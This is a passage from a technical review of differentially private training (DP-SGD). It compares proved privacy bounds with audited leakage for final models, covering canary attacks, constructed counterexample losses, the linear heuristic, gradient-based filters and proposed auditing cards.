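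Their first bound is for a region of diameter D and does not grow with T. It is αx²/(2σ²), where x is slightly more than D and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one step. This is exactly the privacy loss when only the final step's noise hides a gap of size x, so the bound ignores any privacy gained from noise in earlier steps. Chien and Li object that the bound is worse than output perturbation and does not approach zero as the dataset grows.

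The second bound, from Kong and Ribero, does not require a bounded region. After E passes over the data, the composition bound is equivalent to E visible uses of a record, and theirs is equivalent to 2 + 2Eθ, where θ depends on how much a training step can widen the gap between two models whose datasets differ in that record. Without clipping, and with a nearly convex loss, θ can be as low as one over the number of batches per pass. At that value of θ, their bound for 50 passes of 100 batches is equivalent to three visible uses instead of 50.

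Clipping removes this advantage. The proof allows a clipped step to stretch the gap by a factor of at least √2, which puts θ above one half. The resulting privacy bound is more than 2 + E uses, so it exceeds the composition bound for any number of passes. Training a neural network normally requires clipping, because nobody knows a useful limit on its gradients in advance.

#### Training without gradients

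Zeroth-order methods such as DP-ZO move the model in random directions and measure the loss on either side. They need much less memory than DP-SGD, and developers have used them to fine-tune language models with more than 60 billion parameters under DP. The usual private version adds noise only along the direction of each move. Composition works well for this version because the data affect only the length of the move. Amplification by iteration does not work well, because noise along one direction cannot mask differences in other directions between models trained on neighboring datasets.

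Chien, Chen and Li (2026), in *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States*, split the noise into a part along the chosen directions and a smaller part in all directions. This gives the first privacy bound for zeroth-order training that stops growing with the number of steps T. For smooth, convex losses in a ball of radius R, the bound levels off after about Rn√d/(KΔ) steps, where d is the number of parameters, K the number of directions per step and Δ the clipping limit.

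The analysis also changes how to choose K, the number of directions. Under composition, K does not affect privacy when the total noise is fixed. When the intermediate models are hidden, a larger K lowers the bound, and perpendicular directions work better than independent random ones.

The √d in the threshold is a serious obstacle for large models. With a billion parameters, 1,000 training examples and R = K = Δ = 1, the threshold is about 32 million steps. The formula also assumes a convex loss, which language models don't have. For non-convex losses, Chien and colleagues provide a numerical procedure, but it still requires a smooth loss, bounded gradients and a bounded region.

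None of these theorems gives a better guarantee than composition for a neural network trained with DP-SGD at ordinary settings. Hiding the intermediate models does not improve privacy for some non-convex losses, as the next section explains, so a better theorem has to use some property that rules those losses out. Steinke and colleagues have proposed using the exact formula for linear losses as a heuristic, without a proof that it applies to neural networks.

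## Can the final model leak as much as the whole training run?

The final model can leak as much as the whole training run in the simplest case, such as the previous section's example of constant gradients and a canary used at every step. The final model in that example already contains the sum of the canary's contributions and the noise from every step.

Random batches make the question harder because the canary then takes part in only some of the steps. An attacker who sees every model can measure each step's noisy gradient sum along the canary's direction. One very high measurement is stronger evidence of the canary than the same total spread over many steps, so this attacker can give it more weight, which an attacker who sees only the final sum cannot do. With a sampling rate of q = 0.01, σ = 1 and T = 2,700 steps, a rough calculation suggests that the first attacker can reach a μ of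 about q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) ≈ 0.68 and the second a μ of about q√T/σ ≈ 0.52. At δ = 10⁻⁵, these correspond to an ε of about 2.8 and 2.1. The final model can make up this difference only if the training algorithm itself weights each measurement this way and stores the result.

### A loss function that stores the evidence

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a loss function with this effect and left the rest of DP-SGD unchanged. The model has a single parameter θ, and the learning rate and clipping norm are both 1. Ordinary records have the value 0 and the canary has the value 1, so each reading v is pure noise, or noise plus 1 if the canary was in the batch. The score of a reading is

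L(v) = ln(1 − q + q · e^((2v − 1)/(2σ²))),

the logarithm of how much more probable that reading is when the canary is in the dataset. For an attacker who sees every step, adding up these scores gives the best possible test.

The construction stores the running total of the scores in the higher digits of θ and the latest reading in the lower digits. The gradient of the loss combines three operations.

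1. Round θ to the nearest 10 to recover the running total. The remainder is the latest reading, v.
2. Compute L(v).
3. Add L(v) to the total, rounded to two decimal places and multiplied by 1,000, and subtract the old reading.

DP-SGD then adds the next reading. Suppose q = 0.1, σ = 1 and θ = 341.2. This θ is the sum of the running total, 340, which represents a score of 0.34, and the latest reading, 1.2. That reading has a score of about 0.10, so the total rises by about 100 to 440. If the next reading is −0.6, the new θ is 439.4.

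Clipping would normally block a change of 100, because it limits each record's contribution to 1. The construction avoids this by dividing the change among all the records in the batch. With a billion records, each contributes about a ten-millionth, far below the clipping norm.

The attacker decodes the final parameter in the same way and adds the score of the last reading to get the total for the whole run. Rounding each score loses a little information, but a finer encoding would reduce that loss.

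Annamalai tested the construction on ten billion zeros, with and without a single 1, using 5,000 runs of each kind. The audited ε matched proved values of 1, 2, 4 and 10 in two settings, one with 100 steps and q = 0.1 and the other with 1,024 steps and q = 0.01. In a third setting, with little noise, a linear loss would have leaked far less through the final model than through the full sequence of models, but the constructed loss still leaked almost everything. The audited figures are estimates, not lower bounds, because they have no confidence intervals and sometimes slightly exceed the proved values. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, because the construction itself shows how evidence from earlier steps reaches the final model.

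### What the counterexample rules out

Before this result, audits of the final model usually gave estimates well below the proved ε, and some researchers expected that a tighter bound would be proved. The counterexample shows that keeping the intermediate models secret is not enough to lower the bound for every loss function. The proof for DP-SGD places no condition on the loss or the dataset, so a constructed loss and a dataset of ten billion zeros are both fair tests of it.

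The result is consistent with the convex bounds in the previous section and with the bounds for smooth non-convex losses. Both assume that the gradient has no jumps, but here it jumps whenever θ crosses a rounding boundary. Smoothing the jumps would still leave a gradient that changes very quickly, and the non-convex bounds are weak for such losses.

The result also does not show that ordinary models leak this much. A developer who trains a network with ReLU units and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, does not design it to store likelihood scores. Annamalai leaves open whether such losses have some unknown property that makes hiding the intermediate models useful.

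### Gradients fixed before training

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) uses ordinary networks and data. The attacker inserts gradient canaries but sees only the final model, so she must choose the whole sequence of gradients before training starts.

She uses the same canary as Nasr and colleagues' step-by-step audit, with the full length C in one parameter's coordinate and zero in all the others. But she scores only the complete training run, by measuring how far that parameter moved from its starting value.

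This attack avoids two weaknesses of planted images. First, an image's gradient may be shorter than C, and its length changes during training and differs between networks. At the start of training, for example, the canary image had a much shorter gradient in a small convolutional network than in a ResNet, a larger type of image classifier. Second, an auditor who plants an image has to infer its influence indirectly from the final loss, while an attacker with a gradient canary knows exactly which parameter to check.

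The attack works in large networks because real gradients are very small in any one coordinate, which is why a randomly chosen coordinate was good enough. A gradient of length C spread evenly over p parameters has about C/√p in each. (Cebere and colleagues give a smaller estimate, with p in place of √p, but clipping limits the square root of the sum of squares, so √p is the safer choice.) The smaller of the two CIFAR-10 networks has 62,006 parameters, so a gradient has about 0.004C in each coordinate. Even if all 128 gradients in a batch had the same sign in the chosen coordinate, they would add up to about 0.5C, compared with noise of 4C. Any steady drift also matters little, because it affects runs with and without the canary equally.

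The third network in the experiments, trained on housing data, had only 68 parameters and batches of 400. By the same calculation, the real gradients could add up to 48C in one coordinate, and choosing a parameter at random no longer gave a tight audit. The attacker knows the data, the batches and the initial parameters, so she can first simulate the training several times without noise and choose the parameter that real gradients move least. With this choice, the audit was nearly tight.

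### Inserting the canary less often

The main experiments compared three schedules, each with 250 insertions. The attacker knew which records were in each batch, so the proof did not count random sampling as protection, and the proved ε was the same for all three. The table also gives a rough calculation of the μ that would remain in the final model if the canary did not affect the real gradients. The proved μ is about 4.0 in every row.

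| Canary inserted | Training steps | Calculated μ in the final model | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 250 | 4.0 | Tight |
| At every 5th step | 1,250 | 1.8 | Not tight |
| At every 25th step | 6,250 | 0.8 | Not tight, and weaker |

The canary moves its parameter by the same total amount on each schedule, but the longer runs add more noise. The attack still did much better in every case than the usual attack, which uses the loss of a mislabelled image.

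Cebere and colleagues conclude that, for an algorithm that must accept any gradient sequence, hiding the intermediate models does not improve the privacy guarantee for a record that takes part in every step. The result held for both CIFAR-10 networks, for unknown random initial parameters, and for a pre-trained network whose last layer was trained privately.

The auditors chose the threshold using the same scores they used to report their results. They defend this by noting that DP holds against any classifier, but that does not make their confidence intervals valid. With the correction by Dorseuil and colleagues described earlier, the audit was still nearly tight at proved values of 4 and 8.

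### When later gradients react to the canary

The calculation in the table assumes that the canary does not affect real gradients, but the proof cannot assume this. An early push from the canary might change the parameters so that later real gradients push in the same direction, which would preserve or even magnify the difference.

To find out how far this effect could go, Cebere and colleagues let the attacker design the loss landscape by choosing the gradient at every parameter value. They used one parameter and a canary that takes part only in the first step, where it moves the parameter by C. The landscape has a ridge at C/2, and all B real records in the batch push the parameter away from it as hard as clipping allows. The attacker sees the parameter's final value.

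The experiments covered 25 steps, batches of 1 to 16 records and noise multipliers from 1 to 8. With batches of 16, the audited ε stayed at its first-step value, so the audit was tight. With smaller batches, the audited ε fell, and more noise made it fall further, because noise can push the parameter back across the ridge before the real gradients have moved it far away.

Even then, the leakage levelled off above zero. On a convex loss, the privacy loss of a record used only once fades roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T training steps, but on this landscape some evidence of the record remains however long training lasts. Some machine unlearning methods try to remove a record's influence from a trained model by continuing noisy training without the record. Cebere and colleagues point out that such methods therefore cannot guarantee complete removal for non-convex losses in general.

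The tight result for large batches is less convincing than it looks. As defined, the process adds noise with a standard deviation of σC in the first step but only σC/B in each later step. With B = 16, the 24 later steps would lower μ by only about 4% even on a landscape with a constant slope, so the ridge could prevent only a small drop.

DP-SGD divides the first step by the batch size, as it does later steps, so the later noise is as large relative to the canary's contribution as the noise in the first step. Over many steps, this noise blurs the exact starting point, and the final parameter reveals only which side of the ridge it started on. At σ = 1, an attacker who knows only the side guesses correctly 69% of the time, which gives a true ε of about 0.8. The Gaussian conversion that the auditors used would turn the same error rates into an ε of 4.4, the full proved value for the first step.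 The auditors found a good fit to the Gaussian curve, but they tested it on the process with smaller later noise. To preserve all the evidence over a long run, a loss landscape would have to store the exact result of the first step, as Annamalai's loss stores its scores.

### How the two papers fit together

Both constructions need the real records to push the parameter much harder than the noise does. In Annamalai's example, adding 0.10 to the stored score takes a combined push of about 100. Under clipping, a batch of 128 records is just large enough to produce this. But under Poisson sampling the batch size typically varies by about 11 records either way, so the push would be off by about 9. Errors of that size would soon corrupt the stored totals, which are only 10 apart. With a billion records per batch, the typical error falls to about 0.003.

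Cebere and colleagues object that Annamalai implicitly assumes large batches and so overlooks that hiding the intermediate models might improve privacy when batches are small. The two results are compatible. As Annamalai claims, no theorem can guarantee this improvement for all losses and batch sizes, but a theorem that requires small batches might still be true.

The evidence for such a theorem is limited. The ridge attack fell short with small batches, but another landscape might do better. Cebere and colleagues checked numerically that the ridge was in the best place, but they did so only for runs of two steps and compared it only with ridges in other places.

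Only very small batches count as small here. Batches of 16 gave a tight audit even at σ = 8, and the CIFAR-10 networks in the same paper used batches of 128 at σ = 4. If that boundary is roughly right, ordinary private training is well inside the large-batch range. A useful theorem would then also need to rely on how real gradients behave, since the records in an ordinary batch do not all move one parameter by the maximum permitted amount.

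### Why the survey still counts this setting as not tight

In their 2025 survey, Annamalai and colleagues cite Cebere and colleagues' audit as the only one that combines gradient canaries with access to only the final model, and they mark this combination as not tight. Modi and colleagues, however, list the same audit as nearly tight.

The audit was tight when the canary took part in every step, which corresponds to full-batch training. In most DP-SGD runs, a record takes part in a small fraction of the steps, and the audits closest to this setting fell short of the bound. The survey suggests that a tighter proof may be needed, but an attack that made better use of later gradients could also close the gap.

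The survey is less consistent about whether the audit is end-to-end. One table marks it as end-to-end, while a later table recommends it for cases where an audit doesn't have to be. The audit doesn't meet the survey's own definition of end-to-end, because inserting gradients changes the program. The survey also rates auditing with dataset canaries as "tight" when only the final model is visible, and Annamalai's counterexample is one of the audits supporting that rating.

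### Could a real record produce these gradients?

An end-to-end auditor can plant records but cannot insert gradients. Pradhan and colleagues think attackers are unlikely to control gradients directly in practice, and Modi and colleagues note that the proved bound may overstate leakage where such attacks are impossible. Cebere and colleagues design their audit by assuming that some record could generate the sequence of gradients, and they measure the leakage that would result.

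To match their strongest canary, a record would need a gradient that is at least as long as the clipping norm at every step, always points in the same direction, and overlaps little with other records' gradients. Ordinary training makes the first two conditions hard to meet. As a network learns a record, its error on that record falls and the gradient shrinks. The gradient's direction also changes, because it depends on parameters that training keeps updating.

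A designed image can meet the third condition better than a natural one. In tests where the auditor saw every step, Nasr and colleagues compared a blank image, an adversarial example (an image altered to mislead the network) and an image designed so that its gradient would be perpendicular to an estimate of the other records' gradients. The designed image gave clearly tighter results, but its design relied on seeing the current parameters.

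Training only the last layer comes closer to the ideal. The earlier layers are frozen, so a record always has the same features, and its gradient is the product of those features and the current prediction error. If few other records share the features, the gradient keeps nearly the same direction and other records' gradients interfere with it little. This may explain why the last-layer audit reached 8.06 at a proved ε of 10 with an ordinary planted record.

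Feng and Tramèr's tampered pre-trained models, described earlier, almost fully meet all three conditions. In their experiments, at least 97% of the chosen record's clipped gradient fell on a few parameters that other records don't change. The developer then runs unmodified DP-SGD, and the attacker only needs to query the finished model.

Feng and Tramèr fine-tuned such models on CIFAR-10 with most layers frozen and calculated the leakage from the expected distributions instead of estimating it from many runs. If the gradient stays fully concentrated on the chosen parameters throughout training, the lower bound is 64% of the proved ε when that ε is 1, and 72% to 73% when it is 3, 5 or 8. They argue that the gradient stays concentrated but do not prove it in every setting.

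Random batches can account for most of the missing quarter or so. The run with a proved ε of 3 had σ = 1, a sampling rate of 0.01 and 2,700 steps, the same values as in the example at the start of this section. The chosen parameters only accumulate the readings, so the attacker gets their sum, not the weighted scores. The rough calculation gave an ε of 2.1 for the sum, close to Feng and Tramèr's figure of about 2.2. They also found that the bound becomes tighter as the noise multiplier rises, which fits this explanation, since weighting the readings helps less when each one is noisier.

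A real record can therefore have nearly the same effect as a gradient canary, at least in a network that someone has prepared for it. Feng and Tramèr conclude that any tighter bound for the final model must rely on assumptions that exclude such networks. Neither they nor Cebere and colleagues show that a record can do the same in an honestly trained network.

In the ridge landscape, the record would also have to steer the gradients of all the other records after its own last use. Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that one record could do both, even in a manipulated model, and leave the question open for common architectures.

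## Which number should be trusted, the proved one or the audited one?

When a developer trains a network from random parameters, with random batches and a proved ε of 10, the best audits of the final model reach an ε of only 3 or 4. Which number the developer should plan around depends on why they differ. The audit may have used too few training runs, the attack may have been weak, or the proof may be loose for an attacker who sees only the final model.

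### Finding the cause of a gap

An auditor can calculate whether too few runs are the main reason her audited ε is low. Suppose the final model's true ε is 6.34 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and she has trained 512 models with the canary and 512 without it. By the rough calculation used in earlier sections, a perfect attack would typically give an audited ε of about 5.1. If her result is close to 5.1, she needs more runs to improve it, but if it is 1.7, most of the gap from 6.34 has some other cause.

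An auditor can tell that an attack is weak when someone finds a stronger one. In the CIFAR-10 audits by Modi and colleagues, for example, auditing with ClipBKD gave an ε six times as large as auditing with a mislabelled image. An auditor can also test her attack on models trained without noise, where it should almost always succeed.

No audit can establish that a proof is loose, because only a better proof can lower the bound, but an auditor can collect indirect evidence. The best evidence would be a calculation that predicts a value below the proved bound without relying on any attack, together with attacks that approach this value and never exceed it.

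### What would leak if the loss were linear

In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke and colleagues provide such a calculation. A linear loss has the same gradient at every value of the parameters, so a record pushes the model by the same amount and in the same direction every time it enters a batch. With a clipping norm of 1, and with the batch size absorbed into the learning rate, the final model is

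θ_T = θ₀ − η · [ Σₜ Σᵢ vᵢ + N(0, σ²T·I) ],

where the inner sum covers the records in the batch at step t and vᵢ is the clipped gradient of record i. The privacy loss follows in three steps.

1. Tell the attacker the starting model and which other records entered each batch. Extra information can only help her.
2. Let her subtract everything she can compute. What remains is noise plus K copies of the canary's gradient, where K is the number of batches that contained the canary. K follows a Binomial(T, q) distribution.
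3. Keep only the component along the canary's gradient, because the noise in all other directions is the same with or without the canary.

If the canary's gradient has length 1, the attacker has to tell

Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T)  from  N(0, σ²T).

For linear losses, the ε of this pair is exact, because no attacker can achieve a larger ε and a one-parameter model whose other records have zero gradients leaks this much.

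The linear formula agrees with composition for full batches, but they can differ widely for random batches. With T = 1,000 steps, q = 0.001, σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the canary is included once on average. An attacker who sees every step can look for a single reading above 3, which is six standard deviations of the noise. Such a reading occurs in about 33 runs per million with the canary and one per million without it. After subtracting δ, the ratio is about 23, so composition cannot give an ε below ln 23 ≈ 3.1. An attacker who sees only the final model must detect the canary's contribution in the combined noise of all 1,000 steps, which has a standard deviation of 15.8. The linear formula gives an ε of about 0.23 for this attacker.

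Steinke and colleagues use this formula as a heuristic for neural networks, whose losses are not linear. They argue that existing attacks work best when the canary's gradient stays constant and doesn't affect the other gradients, as in the linear case. Since the formula requires no training runs, a developer can use it to compare settings in advance.

### Testing the heuristic

For each experiment on CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues trained 1,024 Wide ResNets, half of them with a canary. The main setting had a proved ε of 8 and an accuracy of 79%. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model, on PersonaChat, a dataset of conversations. The canaries for Gemma 2 were tokens that never occur in PersonaChat, and the attack measured how much training had changed the model's parameters for those tokens.

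The table shows runs with different batch sizes. The experimenters adjusted the noise to keep the heuristic value roughly constant.

| Model and batch size | Proved ε | Heuristic ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

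Across all batch sizes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 78.2% and 79.9%, and Gemma's prediction error barely changed. The proved ε more than tripled for Gemma while the audited ε stayed at about 2, so the leakage this attack can detect does not follow the proved value.

The results support the heuristic less strongly. The audited values never exceed it and stay flat when the heuristic does, but an attack that misses most of the leakage could produce the same pattern. In the first row, which is the case from the start of this section, the audit used 512 models on each side and found an ε of 1.7, compared with a predicted 6.34. A shortage of runs cannot explain that gap, so either the attack was weak or the network leaked less than a linear model would.

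In another experiment, Steinke and colleagues inserted a constant gradient canary, set all other gradients to zero and ran the process 100,000 times each with and without the canary. The audited ε closely matched the heuristic except in very short runs. This confirms the formula under its own assumptions but is only weak evidence about real networks. On ordinary data, the audited ε stayed below the heuristic for both canary images and gradient canaries. The images gave the stronger audit, although gradients had been stronger when auditors could see every step. The closest match with a real record comes from Feng and Tramèr's tampered networks in the previous section, which leaked about as much as the linear formula predicts.

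### Where the heuristic is too low

Steinke and colleagues also looked for cases in which a final model leaks more than the heuristic predicts. In one kind of case, the loss includes a regulariser, a term that depends only on the parameters. DP-SGD does not clip the regulariser's gradient, because it contains no private data. Suppose the model has a single parameter and the regulariser shrinks it by a fixed fraction at every step. This weakens both the earlier noise and the canary's earlier contributions, which can slightly help the attacker. With three steps, q = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the linear formula gives an ε of 2.222, but halving the parameter at each step gives 2.274.

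A stronger regulariser can erase the effect of every step except the last. The formula's ε sometimes falls as training gets longer, so a single step can leak more than the formula predicts for the whole run. Steinke and colleagues suggest taking the formula's highest value over the full run and all shorter ones. With that correction, the result of halving the parameter exceeded the heuristic by at most 3% in the settings they tried.

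The heuristic fails completely if the model stores its own training history. In one construction, the model has one parameter for each step. If the canary is in the batch at step t, it adds 1 to parameter t. Steinke and colleagues designed the gradients of the other records to remove noise from parameters not yet in use, and to replace each used parameter with a large positive or negative number, depending on whether it was above a threshold. Later noise cannot blur these numbers, so the final model records the steps in which the canary seems to have taken part. The audited ε matched the composition bound. Like Annamalai's counterexample in the previous section, this attack needs large batches. (An arbitrary regulariser can preserve the history too, by moving each step's reading to a new parameter.)

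These constructions are artificial, and Steinke and colleagues don't expect to see them in practice. They conclude from the table that developers may not need the large batches that current practice recommends. But using smaller batches is risky if the heuristic is wrong for the model. If a developer fine-tunes Gemma with batches of 512 because the heuristic stays at 6.0, the proved ε rises from 8 to 26. That allows an outcome to be about 200 billion times more likely with a record than without it, so the proof offers no meaningful protection if the heuristic fails.

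### Removing suspicious records during training

Modi and colleagues treat a low audited ε as a goal in itself. They add a filter to DP-SGD that scores every record by the largest entry in its gradient. After each pass through the data, the filter drops the five highest-scoring records in each class. Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

The filter does not change the proved ε. A record's score depends only on that record and the current noisy model, which the composition proof already treats as public. Dropping a fixed number of records also keeps neighbouring datasets neighbouring. Suppose the scores in D are 9, 7 and 4, the canary in D′ scores 10, and the filter drops the highest-scoring record. It removes the 9 from D and the canary from D′, leaving 7 and 4 in D and 9, 7 and 4 in D′. The datasets still differ by one record, so the usual proof applies to the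 next step.

The filter sharply reduced the audited ε. At a proved ε of 10, the audited value for the ClipBKD canary fell from 3.46 to zero on MNIST and from 2.93 to zero on CIFAR-10. For a mislabelled digit, it fell from 2.45 to 0.69 on MNIST. Accuracy usually fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. The filter worked less well on shopping records, where accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1% at a proved ε of 10 and one of the stricter audits still gave 1.28, down from 2.05.

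#### Did leakage fall, or did the audits miss it?

Modi and colleagues accept that either is possible. The drop may be real because the filter typically removed a mislabelled digit in about the sixth of 100 passes, and the many noisy steps that followed could obscure its influence. They also tested the filter without any DP noise against an attack that uses only predicted labels. An earlier defence called HAMP hides a model's confidence but leaves its labels unchanged, and this attack detected 28.5% of mislabelled canaries in HAMP models at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With the filter, it detected 0.95%. The filter therefore seems to stop the model from memorising these canaries, whereas HAMP only hides the signal that most attacks use.

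Audits may miss the worst privacy loss, because ε is defined as a maximum over all records and datasets. Auditors choose canaries with large gradients because they are easy to detect, but the filter removes records with large gradients. A record just below the filter's threshold can stay in training until the end. The audits may therefore have tested only the records that the filter handles well.

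Modi and colleagues tried to design a canary that the filter would not remove. Starting from an image of a 1 with the label 0, they adjusted its pixels to make the wrong label more plausible to the untrained model and to keep the gradient below the filter's threshold. Each of the 50 adjustments used three simulated training runs. The best setting delayed removal from about the 6th pass to the 17th, but no version lasted all 100 passes. The new canary was also harder to detect from the trained model. Its audited ε was 1.96 without the filter and zero with it, compared with 2.45 and 0.65 for the original image.

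This test covered only one kind of canary on one dataset. The search also used the loss under the untrained model as a stand-in for how detectable the canary would be after training, because optimising detectability directly would have required differentiating through the whole training run.

Attackers who could insert gradients directly did beat the filter. In one test, 500 identical gradient canaries stayed just below the threshold. The audited ε was 27.26 with or without the filter, which works out to the value for an attack that makes no errors in 200 runs on each side. In another test, the gradients of 600 weaker canaries cancelled out those of 500 stronger ones. The filter can remove 500 records from a class over 100 passes, so it removed all the stronger canaries. With nothing to cancel the weaker ones, the audited ε rose from 4.43 to 27.26. Both tests measure the leakage of hundreds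 of records together, so they don't contradict a proved ε of 10 for one record. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the second attack with ordinary inputs because they could not control the gradients well enough.

Both explanations can be partly right. The filter probably reduces leakage for conspicuous records, which are the easiest targets, but the worst case over all records may be unchanged. The filter also removes a larger share of records from small groups. In a version of MNIST where 95% of each class had one colour and 5% another, it removed 21% to 28% of the rare-coloured digits and less than 1% of the others. When the rare colour made up 0.5%, it removed all of those digits.

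### The case for relying on the proved ε

Developers have often claimed that a system is private because attacks on it failed, and many of those claims were wrong. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five defences that had no privacy proof, including HAMP, and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten.

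Part of the problem was averaging over all records. Using 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, Aerni and colleagues found that an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% detected about 4% of training records overall, but the most vulnerable record 99.9% of the time. They also describe a program that publishes whether one particular person is in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else, which would pass an average-based test on any large dataset. End-to-end audits with well-chosen canaries avoid this mistake, but they can still make another that Aerni and colleagues found, which is to use an attack that isn't adapted to the defence.

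Cyffers (2025) argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that a proved ε also has properties that no number of failed attacks can provide. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and developers can add up the losses from several releases. If two models trained on the same data each have an audited ε of 1, those audits don't limit how much could leak to someone who has both. Cyffers also objects to making critics responsible for breaking each new defence, because every method may need its own attack and developers sometimes keep promoting a method after researchers have broken it.

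The proved composition bound also holds if the developer accidentally leaks the checkpoints, because it already assumes that the attacker sees all of them. In the example with 1,000 steps, the linear formula gives an ε of 0.23 for the final model, but the true ε is at least 3.1 if someone steals all the checkpoints.

Cyffers warns against reducing ε by changing the accounting. For example, a company can report a smaller number by protecting only the labels in a dataset, without making the training any more private. Reporting 6.0 instead of 26 for Gemma would be similar, since the training program is the same and only the assumed attacker is weaker. That assumption may be true, but the company then has to keep it true for as long as the data are sensitive.

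### The case for judging what the system releases

The strongest argument against relying only on the proof is that the noise it requires lowers accuracy. Cyffers reports that the best non-private classifiers reach about 90% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while a fully private one with a proved ε of 8 reaches 39.2%. If some of the noise protects only against an attacker who sees every checkpoint, and the developer deletes them all, that noise reduces accuracy for no benefit. Developers who find the loss of accuracy too great may also train without any privacy protection.

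The proved ε can also be a poor guide for comparing systems. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, points out that training runs with the same ε and δ can leak very different amounts if their batch sizes, learning rates or numbers of steps differ. It recommends measuring leakage directly, especially when the proved ε is around 10. An audit that uses the same attack and the same number of models for each run might reveal these differences.

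Aerni and colleagues also compared the five defences against a version of DP-SGD with so little noise that its proved ε was meaningless. At similar accuracy, DP-SGD protected the most vulnerable records better than all five. Someone judging by the proved ε alone would have rejected the best practical defence in the comparison.

This evidence justifies using audits to choose between systems, but not treating an audited ε as a limit on what a system can leak. A developer who needs to make a promise to the people in the data should use the proved ε. If that value is too high to mean much, the developer can still use DP-SGD and report the audit results, but should describe the protection as empirical. Cyffers similarly accepts DP training with a high ε as long as nobody claims a full privacy guarantee for it. Like the audits, the linear heuristic is useful for choosing settings, and it can also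 help spot audits whose results fall suspiciously far below it.

### What a published audit should disclose

Readers often cannot tell what an audited ε refers to. In their survey, Annamalai and colleagues found that several important papers did not state which definition of neighbouring datasets they used. Others reported results in terms of ε and δ although they had audited Gaussian DP. The survey proposes a short "auditing card", modelled on the cards that developers publish with machine-learning models. It would list the guarantee, the definition of neighbouring datasets, the sampling method, the attacker's access and the confidence interval.

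The table fills in an expanded card for one of Modi and colleagues' audits without the filter.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Small convolutional network trained on MNIST |
| Proved guarantee | ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
| Neighbouring datasets | Add/remove |
| Sampling | Poisson |
| Attacker | Plants one blank image and sees the final model |
| Starting parameters | Random, but the same for every model |
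| Training runs | 200 with the canary and 200 without |
| Gaussian conversion, threshold chosen on the same models | Audited ε = 3.71 |
| Gaussian conversion, half the models used to choose the threshold | Audited ε = 1.58 |
| Direct formula, threshold chosen on the same models | Audited ε = 1.07 |
| Direct formula, half the models used to choose the threshold | Audited ε = 0.18 |

The last four rows use the same 400 models, but their results differ by a factor of 20. Only the last method is valid without assuming a Gaussian error curve or ignoring selection bias, and it is very conservative with so few runs. Modi and colleagues prove that hiding intermediate results can make the error curve non-Gaussian, even when every step adds Gaussian noise. An auditor of a final model should therefore report at least one result that doesn't assume a Gaussian curve.

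The card should also give what a perfect attack would typically achieve with the same number of runs, so that readers can judge whether a low value is informative. The auditor should list every canary and attack she tried, including those that failed, and say whether she adapted any to the system's defences. The developer should state what the proved ε covers and for how long. Cyffers gives the example of Apple, which advertised an ε of 1 for its first DP system but allowed a total of 16 per person every day.
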